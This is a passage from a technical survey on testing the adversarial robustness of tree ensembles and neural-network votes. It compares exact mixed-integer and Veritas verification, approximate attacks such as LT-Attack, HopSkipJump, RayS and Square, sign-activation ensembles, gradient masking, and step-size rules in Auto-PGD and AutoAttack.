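For unrestricted ensembles, Kantchelian and colleagues write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints but restricts some variables to whole values. Their worked example has one tree and two features, x₀ and x₁. The tree first checks whether x₀ < 2. If so, it checks whether x₀ < 1 and outputs −2 for yes and 1 for no. Otherwise it checks whether x₁ < 1 and outputs −1 for yes and 2 for no. The input, x₀ = 0 and x₁ = 3, gives −2, and the attacker wants an output of at least 0.

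The program has these parts:

- Split variables p₀, p₁ and p₂ equal 1 if the conditions x₀ < 2, x₀ < 1 and x₁ < 1 hold, and 0 otherwise. A number below 1 is also below 2, so p₁ ≤ p₀.
- Leaf variables l₁ to l₄ record which leaf the input reaches. They add up to 1.
- Further constraints tie the leaves to the splits. At the root, l₁ + l₂ = p₀. Below it, l₁ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1 − l₂ and l₃ ≤ p₂ ≤ 1 − l₄.
- The class constraint is −2l₁ + l₂ − l₃ + 2l₄ ≥ 0. With many trees, the sum runs over all their leaves. For a majority vote, every leaf has the value +1 or −1, and the constraint compares the votes.
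- The objective is the squared ℓ2 distance, 4 − 3p₀ − p₁ + 4p₂.

With the input unchanged, p₀ = p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, so the objective is 0, but the class constraint fails. Raising x₀ to 1 sets p₁ to 0. The tree then outputs 1, and the distance is 1, which is the optimum. For the ℓ∞ norm, the solver minimises an extra variable that must be at least as large as the change to every feature.

Constraints like p₁ ≤ p₀ also handle conflicts between trees. In the example with two opposed trees, tree 1's vote flips only if the feature is below the lower threshold, and tree 2's only if it is above the higher one. The constraint forbids that combination, so the solver never counts both votes as flipped.

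The program also accepts rules about which inputs make sense, for instance that exactly one of several yes-or-no features is set. Such rules matter for tabular data, where an attacker may be able to change some entries easily and others not at all. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) replaces the norm with a list of permitted changes, each assigned an amount of effort, and generates every attack whose total effort is within the attacker's limit.

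Kantchelian and colleagues used the program to compare classifiers that tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Their boosted ensemble had 1,000 trees and a test error of 0.25%, and their forest had 80 trees and an error of 0.20%. On 100 images that every model classified correctly, both tree ensembles could be fooled by smaller changes than any other model, whichever norm the attacker used. The comparison with the neural network is uneven, because they attacked it with gradients, which gave only an upper bound on its smallest adversarial change. But they computed that change exactly for a combination of sixty linear classifiers, which was also harder to fool than the trees.

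They also built a faster approximate attack that tries to change as few features as possible. At each step it changes the one feature that moves the ensemble's score furthest towards the wrong class, and it stops when the class changes. To find that feature, the attack follows all single-feature changes down each tree at once and abandons a branch as soon as reaching it would require changing two features. It therefore visits each node at most once per step, but it misses any leaf that becomes reachable only when two features change together.

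The approximate attack was fast enough to use in training. In each of 1,000 boosting rounds, Kantchelian and colleagues altered up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image and trained the next tree on the altered and original images. The exact solver couldn't finish on the resulting ensemble after a day on a six-core machine, so they reported the smallest change it had found within an hour, which is an upper bound on the true minimum. In the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, these bounds were clearly below the ordinary ensemble's exact distances, so the training made the model weaker by those measures. They also found that an attacker had to change more pixels, but this improvement is less certain because a longer search might have found smaller changes.

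### Searching leaf by leaf

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020), in *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, gave up the guarantee in exchange for speed. Their LT-Attack, short for leaf tuple attack, represents an input by the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. The inputs that share a list form a box, and the attack can compute the point in that box nearest to the original input directly. It then works as follows:

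1. Start from an input that the ensemble already gets wrong, however far away it is.
2. List the reachable combinations of leaves that differ from the current one in a single tree.
3. Among those that the ensemble still gets wrong, move to the one nearest to the original input.
4. Stop when none of them is nearer than the current one.

The attack needs to examine only the trees whose thresholds keep the current point away from the original input. On an MNIST ensemble with 400 relevant trees, it examined about 370 combinations per step and stopped after about 160 steps. Each step took roughly as much computation as one ordinary prediction.

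The search can get stuck even on the first three-tree example. Suppose it starts at a point that fools trees 2 and 3, at an ℓ∞ distance of 0.40. Restoring tree 3's correct vote would bring the point closer, but a majority of the trees would no longer be fooled. Fooling tree 1 first would make that move possible, but this alone doesn't reduce the distance, so the search never takes that step. It stops at 0.40, although the minimum distance is 0.15. A start that fools trees 1 and 2 leads straight to 0.15. Zhang and colleagues therefore use 20 random starts, keep the best result, and also try random jumps when the search stops.

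When the search stops, every single leaf change that would bring the input closer would also put the wrong class behind. Making several of these changes together would put it further behind, so no combination of them can succeed either. This guarantee does not cover combinations that include a leaf from outside this set, such as tree 1's in the example.

Zhang and colleagues compared the attack with the exact program on ensembles for nine or ten datasets. For ordinary boosted trees, the attack's average ℓ∞ distance was between 1.00 and 2.15 times the true minimum. The ratio was at most 1.43 for boosted trees trained to be robust and at most 1.17 for random forests. For the slowest ensembles, the exact averages were computed on fewer inputs than the attack's averages, so some of these ratios include sampling error.

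The worst cases were image datasets. On ordinary boosted trees for MNIST, the true average distance was 0.014 and LT-Attack found 0.029. Cube, a random search designed for trees, found 0.056, and two attacks that use only the ensemble's answers found 0.117 and 0.195. A tester who relied on the last attack would think the ensemble about fourteen times as robust as it is. But the exact solver took 375 seconds per image, while LT-Attack took about a quarter of a second. For 10,000 images, the solver would need 43 days and LT-Attack 40 minutes. On the physics dataset HIGGS, the solver needed 52 minutes for a single input.

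An approximate attack can also distort comparisons between models. As measured by LT-Attack, robust training increased the average distance on MNIST about tenfold, from 0.029 to 0.298. The exact average distance rose about twentyfold, from 0.014 to 0.278. LT-Attack understated the benefit of robust training because its relative error was larger on the ordinary model.

A weaker attack can even reverse which of two models appears more robust. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) tested XGBoost, a popular system for boosted trees, on cybersecurity data. An attack called ZOO, which estimates gradients by making small changes to the input, left accuracy at 0.977 because such changes mostly leave a tree ensemble's output the same. A random search that uses the output scores was far more effective. Retraining on examples from that search lowered accuracy under ZOO to 0.928, so a tester using ZOO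 alone would have concluded that retraining made the model less robust.

### Bounds from both sides

*Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduces Veritas, an algorithm that searches simultaneously for adversarial examples and for a proof that none exists. For a fixed budget, it discards the leaves that no allowed input can reach and looks for the combination of leaves that gives the wrong class its highest possible score.

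The example with two opposed trees shows how the proof works. The budget is 0.2, and a wrong vote counts as +1 and a right vote as −1. The budget is too small to change tree 3's vote, which contributes −1. If we choose the worst leaf of each tree separately, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 = +1, which leaves open whether the vote can go wrong. Veritas then fixes a leaf for tree 1. If tree 1 votes wrongly, tree 2 can't, and the total is at most 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If tree 1 votes correctly, the total is at most −1 + 1 − 1 = −1. Both bounds are negative, so no change within the budget flips the vote.

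Veritas fixes leaves one tree at a time. For each partial choice, it adds up the values of the leaves fixed so far and, for each remaining tree, the highest leaf value compatible with that choice. This total can be too high but never too low. Veritas always continues from the partial choice with the highest total, so the first choice it completes is the best possible. If time runs out earlier, the highest remaining total is still an upper bound on the wrong class's score. To find adversarial examples sooner, Veritas can give less weight to the estimate for the remaining trees, which favours choices that are nearly complete.

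To find the smallest adversarial change, Devos and colleagues repeat the search with larger or smaller budgets, halving the range each time. They did this 1,260 times for MNIST images and boosted ensembles of 50 trees of depth 5, with a limit of ten seconds per search. In 99% of cases, Veritas proved that it had found the true minimum. In their comparison, an earlier method from *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) produced weaker bounds in every search, but this changed the final distance in only 15.5% of cases. The earlier method merges trees into groups and lists the compatible leaves in each group, so the lists soon become too long. It was up to about 3,000 times faster than the mixed-integer program, but it gives only a lower bound on the distance unless it finishes.

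A proven lower bound of this kind is called a certified bound, and the true distance lies between it and an attack's upper bound. Zhang and colleagues computed both bounds and the exact value for the same MNIST ensembles:

| Ensemble and norm | Certified lower bound | Exact distance | LT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, ℓ∞ | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.029 |
| Robustly trained, ℓ∞ | 0.255 | 0.278 | 0.298 |
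| Ordinary, ℓ2 | 0.013 | 0.043 | 0.072 |
| Robustly trained, ℓ2 | 0.273 | 0.701 | 0.996 |
| Ordinary, ℓ1 | 0.013 | 0.207 | 0.341 |

For the ordinary ensemble in the ℓ∞ norm, the certified bound was much closer to the true distance than the attack's bound was. In the ℓ2 and ℓ1 norms, the attack's bound was closer, and the certified ℓ1 distance was only about a sixteenth of the true one. A tester therefore can't tell from a wide gap between the two bounds which one to improve.

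The same approach gives bounds on robust accuracy. Suppose that, at a given budget, a tester has proved robustness for 60 of 100 inputs and found adversarial examples for 30 others. The robust accuracy then lies between 60% and 70%, and the tester can run the exact solver on only the ten undecided inputs.

### Reusing earlier attacks

A tester usually attacks thousands of inputs to the same ensemble, and the successful changes tend to involve the same few features. Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024), in *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, use this to shorten the search. They first attack a few hundred inputs, count how often each feature changes, and select the features that change most often. For each later input, they hold all other features fixed and remove the branches this makes unreachable. On average they kept 19% of the features.

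An adversarial example for the pruned ensemble also works against the full one, because the altered input follows the same path through every tree. But if the pruned search finds nothing, an adversarial example that changes one of the fixed features may still exist. Cascioli and colleagues therefore also tested a mixed search, which runs briefly on the pruned ensemble and moves to the full search if that fails.

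On ten datasets, pruning made the exact program 2.4 to 25.4 times faster and Veritas 1.6 to 35.9 times faster. It made the mixed search up to about seven times faster, but sometimes gave no improvement. The pruned search missed an existing adversarial example for 6.4% of inputs on average and 11.8% at worst. Counting these inputs as robust would overstate robust accuracy by the same number of percentage points. Counting timeouts as robust would overstate it much more, since the pruned exact search ran out of time on about 70% of inputs for a random forest on HIGGS.

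The mixed search finds the adversarial examples that the pruned search misses, provided that the full search finishes in time. Its distances can be too large, however, because it accepts any adversarial example within the budget that the pruned search finds, even if a closer one exists. On boosted trees for MNIST, the exact program's average distance was 0.008 with the full search and 0.029 with the mixed one. Cascioli and colleagues therefore recommend the mixed search for measuring robust accuracy at a fixed budget and warn that it overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

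More recent exact methods come mainly from research on counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what would have to change for a model to decide differently. If any feature may change, the nearest counterfactual gives the smallest adversarial change. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) saves computation on a tree ensemble for reuse in later queries and still guarantees that each answer is optimal. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) replaces the mixed-integer program with constraint programming, which treats each feature directly as a choice among the intervals between thresholds. Its method performed best overall among the exact methods compared on ten datasets.

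### How far this works for neural networks

Mixed-integer programs can also describe neural networks built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A binary variable for each unit indicates which case applies, and the rest of the network is linear. As *Responsible Machine Learning via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) explains, any solution to the program is a genuine adversarial example, and if none exists, the model is provably robust to the attacks considered. For an ensemble, the program would include the units of every member, with the same altered input for all of them and a constraint for the vote.

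*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the practical limit for such programs at a few thousand ReLU units. A standard ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10 has about 188,000, and an ensemble of eight has about 1.5 million. A solver can leave out the binary variables for units that can't switch on or off within the perturbation budget, but it would have to leave out nearly all of them to get down to that limit.

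Testers can also derive a lower bound for an ensemble from certificates for its members. If three of five networks are proven to classify an image correctly under every attack within the budget, the majority vote of all five is correct under those attacks too. For a randomized ensemble, the expected accuracy on that image is at least the probability of drawing a certified member.

Such a bound ignores conflicts between the changes that fool different members. In the example with two opposed trees, the separate distances of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.40 prove only that the vote is safe up to 0.15, while the true limit is 0.40. Diversity training is meant to provide this extra protection, which certificates for separate members can't confirm. Confirming it requires a proof about all the members together. Veritas and the mixed-integer program can supply one for many tree ensembles, but exact solvers can't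 yet do so for ensembles of ResNet-20 networks.

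## Tests that use only the ensemble's outputs

Exact solvers can't yet handle votes of full-sized neural networks, but a tester can check a gradient attack on such a vote against attacks that need no gradient. Label-only attacks use just the predicted class, while score-based attacks also use logits or probabilities. Both need many queries, and if the ensemble combines all its members, each query takes one forward computation per member. With 100 members, an attack that makes 25,000 queries per image therefore takes 2.5 million forward computations per image.

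### Searching with labels alone

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, uses the fact that labels are most informative at a decision boundary. Elsewhere, small changes to the image all give the same label. At the boundary, about half of them give a wrong label, and which half depends on how the boundary is oriented. The attack looks for the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong:

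1. Mix the original image with more and more random noise until the classifier gets it wrong.
2. Run a binary search on the line between this image and the original to find a point just on the wrong side of the boundary.
3. Add B small random changes u_b of equal length to that point, one at a time, and query each result. Set φ_b to +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average (1/B) Σ φ_b·u_b estimates the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region.
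4. Step in that direction, halving the step until the classifier gets the new point wrong, and return to step 2.

B starts at 100 and grows with the square root of the number of iterations. In the ℓ∞ norm, the attack uses only the signs of the estimated direction.

The method suits a majority vote. Suppose member 1 of three is wrong, member 3 is right, and the current point lies on member 2's boundary. Near this point, the vote changes exactly when member 2 changes its answer, so the estimate gives the right direction for fooling member 2. The attacker doesn't need to know which member is decisive, and the other members' gradients can't cancel the estimate.

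However, the search is local. In the first example with three trees, a run that starts with trees 2 and 3 wrong may never reach inputs that fool tree 1, even though tree 1 is easier to fool. Chen and colleagues prove convergence only for a smooth boundary and exact gradients, and only to a point where small moves along the boundary no longer help. A vote's boundary is not smooth, because it has corners where the decisive member changes.

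They also tested the attack on a random forest, an ensemble without gradients. The forest read each pixel of a handwritten digit as black or white, with the cutoff at half brightness, and classified 94.5% of unaltered digits correctly. HopSkipJump's median ℓ2 distance fell to 3 after 3,000 queries, and with 25,000 queries the attack succeeded within that distance on 99% of the digits. An older label-only attack still had a median distance of 5.

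RayS (Chen and Gu, 2020), designed for the ℓ∞ norm, searches a fixed set of directions instead of estimating one. In each direction, every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. RayS starts with all values moving up, then tries reversing one block of them at a time. For each new direction, it first queries the classifier with the image moved by the shortest distance that has produced a wrong label so far. If the label is right, RayS discards the direction after that single query. If the label is wrong, a binary search finds the new, shorter distance. After trying every block, RayS halves the block size.

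The single query saves a lot of computation, but it assumes that an image with the right label at one distance also has the right label at every shorter distance. This assumption holds for a two-class vote of linear members that all classify the original correctly, because a member that becomes wrong along a straight line stays wrong. A neural network's prediction can become wrong and then right again as the distance grows, so RayS may discard a direction that contains a closer adversarial example. Even so, Chen and Gu found that RayS lowered the accuracy of some published defences by up to 28 percentage points more than PGD did.

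### Why Square gets little from a vote count

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) describes a random search on the classifier's scores. The attack tries to lower the margin, f_y(x) − max f_k(x), where the maximum is over the wrong classes k (*On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, 2024). At each step, it changes the pixels in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if the margin falls. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) notes that the attack always uses the full perturbation budget.

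When the ensemble returns logits, Square can make progress in small steps. Suppose one of five members has a margin of 2.0 and each well-placed square lowers it by 0.7. The margin falls to 1.3, then 0.6, then −0.1, at which point the member misclassifies the input. If the ensemble returns only its vote count, the count stays at five to zero after the first square, as it would after a useless one. An attack that keeps only improvements therefore discards the square and starts again from 2.0, while one that also accepts ties keeps it along with squares that leave the margin unchanged or raise it.

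Square gets more feedback from a vote of 100 members than from a smaller vote, because some member is more likely to be close to switching. A tester with access to the members can also get feedback when no member switches, still without gradients, by using their summed margins as Square's score and checking each candidate against the real vote.

### Answers that change between queries

A random draw interferes with these attacks differently. Suppose an image has margins of 2.0 and 0.5 on the two members of a randomized ensemble, and Square has recorded the 0.5. A new square lowers both margins by 0.4. If the next query draws the first member, Square gets a score of 1.6, which is worse than the recorded 0.5, so it rejects a change that helped against both members.

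HopSkipJump has a similar weakness in its binary search, where one misleading label sends the search into the wrong half of the line. On handwritten digits, the search takes about 15 queries, so if the classifier replaces one label in 20 at random, more than half of the searches contain at least one replaced label. Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) found in *PopSkipJump* that this amount of noise raised HopSkipJump's median distance from 0.006 to 0.022. Repeating each query three times and taking the majority label lowered the median to 0.007, but it rose to 0.013 when one label in ten was replaced.

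Their own attack, PopSkipJump, stayed at 0.006 in both cases. It models the probability of the true label as an S-shaped curve along the search line and estimates the curve's position, slope and noise level from the classifier's answers. It then calculates how many random changes it needs to estimate the direction as well as HopSkipJump does without noise. Very noisy classifiers can require a million queries. PopSkipJump worked about as well on several randomized defences as HopSkipJump did on the same networks without them. One of these defences was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and so resembles drawing a member from an ensemble.

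PopSkipJump searches for the point where a wrong class becomes as likely as the true one, which is not quite the right goal for attacking a randomized ensemble. With three equally likely members and two classes, that point is on the boundary of their majority vote. An input that fools only one member lowers the expected accuracy to 67%, but it doesn't meet PopSkipJump's criterion for success.

### Votes of sign-activation networks

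Xue, Roshan and colleagues have made some of the strongest claims for votes without gradients. The members of their ensembles have no useful gradients either, because each hidden unit outputs only +1 or −1, depending on the sign of its input. Training uses stochastic coordinate descent to minimise the 01 loss, which is the share of wrong answers. Each step changes a few randomly chosen weights by a fixed amount, picks the best threshold, and keeps the change if the loss falls. The result depends on the random start, so the group trains many networks and takes a majority vote.

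*Accuracy of White Box and Black Box Adversarial Attacks* (Xue and Roshan, 2023) compared four kinds of ensemble on 45 two-class tasks, one for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes. Without an attack, all four had an accuracy in the mid to high 80s percent.

| Hidden units | Loss | Training | Accuracy under white-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Cross-entropy | Gradients | near 0% |
| Sign | Cross-entropy | Substitute gradients | near 0% |
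| ReLU | Cross-entropy | Coordinate descent | near 0% |
| Sign | 01 loss | Coordinate descent | 31% |

The attack fooled even the last ensemble on nearly two thirds of the images it had classified correctly, and the resulting 31% accuracy is worse than guessing between two classes. Xue and Roshan suggest that the remaining protection comes from the 01 loss. But the last ensemble differs from each of the others in at least two ways, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

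The attack is probably also weaker on the last ensemble. PGD needs a substitute gradient to make progress on sign units. The second ensemble was trained with such a substitute, so its weights suit one. The last ensemble was trained by coordinate descent, which never uses a substitute, so the same kind of gradient may point in much worse directions there. The 31% is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and perhaps a loose one.

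Transfer attacks leave open whether the 01-loss ensemble is truly robust. Adversarial examples made against the ReLU ensemble fooled the second ensemble completely but the 01-loss ensemble much less. *On the transferability of adversarial examples between convex and 01 loss models* reports that adversarial examples also transfer poorly between 01-loss models. If this holds under stronger attacks, an attacker would struggle to fool a majority of such networks at once, so a vote could be truly robust. But the DVERGE networks also resisted examples made against one another, and they still failed completely individually.

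The label-only evidence comes from medical data. In 2020, Yang, Yang and colleagues, in *Accurate and adversarially robust classification of medical images and ECG time-series*, used HopSkipJump to estimate the smallest ℓ2 change that fools each ensemble. They ran it ten times per image and kept the smallest change. Each ensemble had 100 voters, except for ResNet-18, which had ten. Each run took so long that they tested only five images per dataset. The averages over those five images are:

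| Ensemble | Chest X-rays | Tissue images |
|---|---|---|
| Sign units, 01 loss | 12.3 | 23.1 |
| Sign units, cross-entropy in the final unit | 14.8 | 29.7 |
| Sigmoid units, trained with gradients | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| LeNet | 2.0 | 22.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 1.7 | 23.1 |
| Random forest | 10.7 | 19.3 |

The ensemble trained by coordinate descent with cross-entropy instead of the 01 loss did best on both datasets, which counts against the idea that the 01 loss provides the protection. But the 01-loss ensemble led on one of the two datasets of heartbeat recordings, and the cross-entropy ensemble led on the other.

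These distances are upper bounds, and HopSkipJump may overestimate the true distance more for some models than for others. On boosted trees for handwritten digits, two label-only attacks had found distances about eight and fourteen times the exact minimum. Errors of that size could easily reverse the order of the models in the table. A mixed-integer program can often compute a random forest's exact distance, so comparing that with HopSkipJump's result for the forest would have been a useful check.

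Xue and Roshan (2024), in *Accuracy of TextFooler black box adversarial attacks*, tested text classifiers with TextFooler, which replaces important words with similar ones until the classifier makes a mistake. On film reviews, it lowered the accuracy of an eight-network 01-loss vote from 82% to 51%, and that of the sigmoid ensemble from 85% to zero. TextFooler relies on output probabilities, and for the vote these were only the shares of members that chose each class. Xue and Roshan say that these shares were not useful enough for an effective attack, the same difficulty that Square has with a vote count.

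They also found that neither the coarse scores nor the 01 loss is enough to stop TextFooler. On the same reviews, the attack cut the accuracy of an eight-vote ensemble of convolutional 01-loss networks from 84.9% to 0.2%. After they changed how the networks pool information across a sentence, a new version kept 67.9% accuracy. The protection thus depended heavily on the pooling method, and an attack adapted to the new method might remove it.

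No one appears to have published an independent re-test of these ensembles. Xue and Roshan report that nobody has won a public challenge to break their CIFAR-10 models, but this is weak evidence of robustness unless we know who tried. An earlier sign-activation network was less resistant. In *Image classification and retrieval with random depthwise signed convolutional neural networks* (2018), adversarial examples made on a small substitute network lowered its accuracy to 51%, about as low as that of three ordinary networks.

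Exact computation could provide a better test. The 2024 paper describes networks with one hidden layer of 20 sign units, so an ensemble of eight has 160 units and an ensemble of 100 has 2,000. Mixed-integer programs can sometimes handle a few thousand units, so exact computation may be possible even for the larger ensemble.

### A front end that hides the gradient

A network can mask its gradients even if every part of it is differentiable. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small image-denoising network in front of a trained classifier. They froze the classifier and trained only the denoiser on adversarial examples, for at most one epoch and with a learning rate of around 0.000001. The denoiser therefore hardly changed the image, but it made gradient attacks on the combined network nearly useless. The gradients were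 neither infinite nor unusually small, so a check for numerical faults found nothing.

They then built randomized ensembles that drew one of three such networks for each query. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-18 classifiers without adversarial training, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| Attack | One network | One network with front end | Random draw from three | Random draw from three with front ends |
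|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 92% | 91% |
| PGD | 0% | 88% | 2% | 89% |
| Square | 1% | 1% | 76% | 74% |
| PGD with gradients estimated from scores | 3% | 5% | 66% | 64% |
| BPDA | not run | 0% | not run | 3% |

Of the two attacks, the front end defeats only PGD and the random draw defeats only Square, but an ensemble with both defenses resists both attacks. Running Auto-PGD with gradients averaged over repeated draws, and then Square, lowered the last ensemble's accuracy only to 70%. On ImageNet, the random draw without front ends didn't stop Square, which reduced accuracy to 2%, the same as for a single network. The three members of the ImageNet ensemble may have shared the same public weights.

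BPDA succeeds because the front end hardly changes the image. The attack skips the front end on the backward pass and uses the classifier's own gradient. Boytsov and colleagues also used a transfer attack, which runs Auto-PGD on the classifier alone and feeds the result to the complete network.

The best-known figure, 90.8%, comes from a different version whose classifiers were adversarially trained at a budget of 2/255. It is this ensemble's accuracy on 500 images, give or take 2.5 points, under the AutoAttack suite at 8/255, with Auto-PGD adapted to random draws. The transfer attack reduced accuracy to 18.2%. With adversarial training at 8/255 instead, accuracy was 80.2% under AutoAttack and 45.2% under the transfer attack.

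For a single network of the 2/255 version, accuracy was 92.4% under gradient attacks but fell to 41.0% when Square was added, and this gap revealed the masking. In the randomized ensemble, adding Square lowered accuracy only from 92.4% to 90.8%, so the gap almost disappeared even though the masking was still there.

Attacking one member at a time would have made Square effective again. If each member is as vulnerable as the single network, Square can fool a chosen member on 59% of the images. Even if those changes fool neither of the other two members, the ensemble's expected accuracy is at most 0.59 × 2/3 + 0.41, or about 80%.

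Random draws don't always defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also tested random draws from three networks of different designs, without front ends, after adversarial training at 2/255. Accuracy was 64% under plain PGD but 29% under AutoAttack, about the same as the members' average of 30% when PGD attacked each one separately.

### What a failed black-box attack shows

A label-only attack that beats a white-box attack is a sign of masking, but one that does worse may simply be a weak attack.

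Devvrit and colleagues ran RayS on their mixed vote to show that masking had not inflated their results. Accuracy under RayS was 62.57%, which showed that the attack on the summed logits was weak. It doesn't show that the 57.32% under their best white-box attack is close to the true robust accuracy, because a vote that is hard for both attacks to fool would give the same two figures.

RayS was also too weak to confirm the advantage of mixing training methods. A vote of three TRADES networks kept 62.6% accuracy under RayS, practically the same as the mixed vote, although the mixed vote was 2.4 points more accurate under the best white-box attack. With 2,500 images, each RayS figure has a sampling error of about one point.

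Even on a network without gradient masking, a black-box attack can be much weaker than a white-box attack. On three ordinary adversarially trained networks, Boytsov and colleagues found that PGD with estimated gradients left accuracy 9 to 13 points higher than PGD with real gradients. If a black-box attack normally leaves accuracy ten points higher, comparing the two attacks will not reveal masking that inflates accuracy under the white-box attack by five points.

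A tester can measure the usual gap between RayS and PGD by running both on each member alone, where PGD works well. If RayS trailed by ten points on the members but by only five on their vote, the white-box attack on the vote would probably be too weak. The tester should also compare the attacks image by image, because RayS may break some images that the white-box attack missed even if it does worse overall. For a randomized ensemble, the tester should first replace the random answers with exact averages over the members, since otherwise even Square can fail on an ensemble that plain PGD breaks almost completely.

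## How iterations, step size and the number of members change the result

A poorly chosen step size can make a gradient attack overstate an ensemble's robustness as badly as a poor loss can. Yu and colleagues attacked an ensemble of eight GAL members that sum their logits, using the same loss and number of iterations each time, and measured 50.7% accuracy with a fixed step size and 31.4% with a shrinking one. A tester therefore has to measure an attack's strength by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the accuracy changes.

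### Steps that are too short or too long

An attack that starts from the unaltered image and takes ten steps of 0.001 can move at most 0.01 away from it, so a test with a budget of 0.03 measures accuracy at 0.01 instead. Under MORA, for example, eight DVERGE members that sum their logits kept 60.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.01, 23.3% at 0.02 and 4.4% at 0.03.

Very long steps jump between the edges of the budget, but fooling an ensemble may require a value in between, because a change that fools one member can make another right. Suppose an attack on a three-member vote has already fooled member 2, and the outcome now depends on one pixel value. Raising it by more than 0.010 fools member 1, but raising it by more than 0.013 makes member 2 right again. Steps of 0.0075, a quarter of the budget, take the change from 0 to 0.0075 and then to 0.015, skipping the range where both members are wrong.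 Steps half as long reach 0.01125, which is inside that range, so the vote is wrong.

Croce and Hein (2020) conclude in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that the number of iterations is a misleading measure of an attack's strength. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations on four adversarially trained networks, using seven fixed step sizes from a hundredth of the perturbation budget to twice the budget. The loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the steps were extremely small, and the runs with extremely small steps ended no better.

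### Two ways to shrink the step

Their alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and decides at fixed checkpoints whether to halve it. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size stayed the same at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far has not improved since.

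The second condition detects cycles. An attack that raises the loss by 1 three times and then lowers it by 3 on the fourth step would keep passing the first test without making progress. After each halving of the step size, Auto-PGD resumes the search from the point with the highest loss so far. It also uses momentum, so each move combines three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

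MORA shrinks its step on a fixed timetable, whether or not the loss is rising. At iteration i of a run of I iterations, the step size is

α = ε(1 + cos(iπ/I))

The table compares the two rules with a fixed step over 100 iterations. The Auto-PGD column shows the case where the attack halves the step at every checkpoint.

| Iteration | Fixed step | Cosine schedule | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25ε | 2ε | 2ε |
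| 25 | 0.25ε | 1.71ε | ε |
| 50 | 0.25ε | ε | 0.5ε |
| 75 | 0.25ε | 0.29ε | 0.125ε |
| 90 | 0.25ε | 0.05ε | 0.03ε |

Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of PGD on 43 defended models. The six versions used three fixed step sizes, each with and without momentum. Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models with cross-entropy and on 37 with the C&W loss, but its average gain over the version that was most often best was only about a point. Replacing cross-entropy with the C&W loss lowered average accuracy by more than four points, so the loss mattered more than the step size for these models.

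The benefit of a shrinking step against ensembles depends heavily on how the members were trained. Yu and colleagues added the cosine schedule to an attack with a fixed step of ε/4 and changed nothing else. Accuracy fell by 13 to 19 points on eight GAL members, depending on the aggregation rule, but by no more than 2.8 points on DVERGE ensembles.

One possible reason is that the GAL members mask their gradients near the original image, and long early steps carry the attack out of that region. Croce and Hein's results fit this explanation. When a fixed step size beat Auto-PGD, it was mostly the extreme size of 2ε, used against defences that masked their gradients.

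Momentum usually makes an attack stronger, but not always. Against three GAL members that sum their logits, adding momentum to plain PGD weakened the attack, raising the measured accuracy from 4.4% to 10.0%.

### AutoAttack and the scale of the logits

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein built around Auto-PGD, leaves the tester no settings to choose. Its standard version for CIFAR-10 contains:

- Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, with one run of 100 iterations.
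- Auto-PGD on a targeted loss, with 100 iterations for each of the nine wrong classes.
- FAB, also with 100 iterations for each wrong class.
- Square, with one run of up to 5,000 queries.

Croce and Hein ran the suite on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. They measured lower accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and by more than ten points for 13 models.

One cause of such differences is that large logits saturate the softmax. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein found that almost every entry of the gradient was rounded to zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD much more effective without changing any of the classifier's decisions.

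Their difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss makes the rescaling unnecessary. Write z_y for the true class's logit, z_other for the highest logit of any other class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest logits overall. Then

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

If the true class has a logit of 12 and the next two classes have 10 and 4, the DLR loss is −(12 − 10)/(12 − 4) = −0.25. Multiplying all the logits by ten leaves it unchanged. The loss needs at least three classes, and the targeted version in AutoAttack needs four, so neither works on two-class tasks like those of Xue and Roshan.

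When an attack on a majority vote optimises the members' summed logits, the DLR loss corrects for the overall scale of the sum but not for differences in scale between members. If one member's logits are ten times as large as the others', that member dominates the sum, even though it still has only one vote. A tester could compute the DLR loss for each member separately and add up the results, which would give the members comparable influence.

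### Too few iterations, or the wrong objective

More iterations will help an attack that performs poorly because it has not converged, but not one that has converged on an objective that doesn't match the ensemble's decision.

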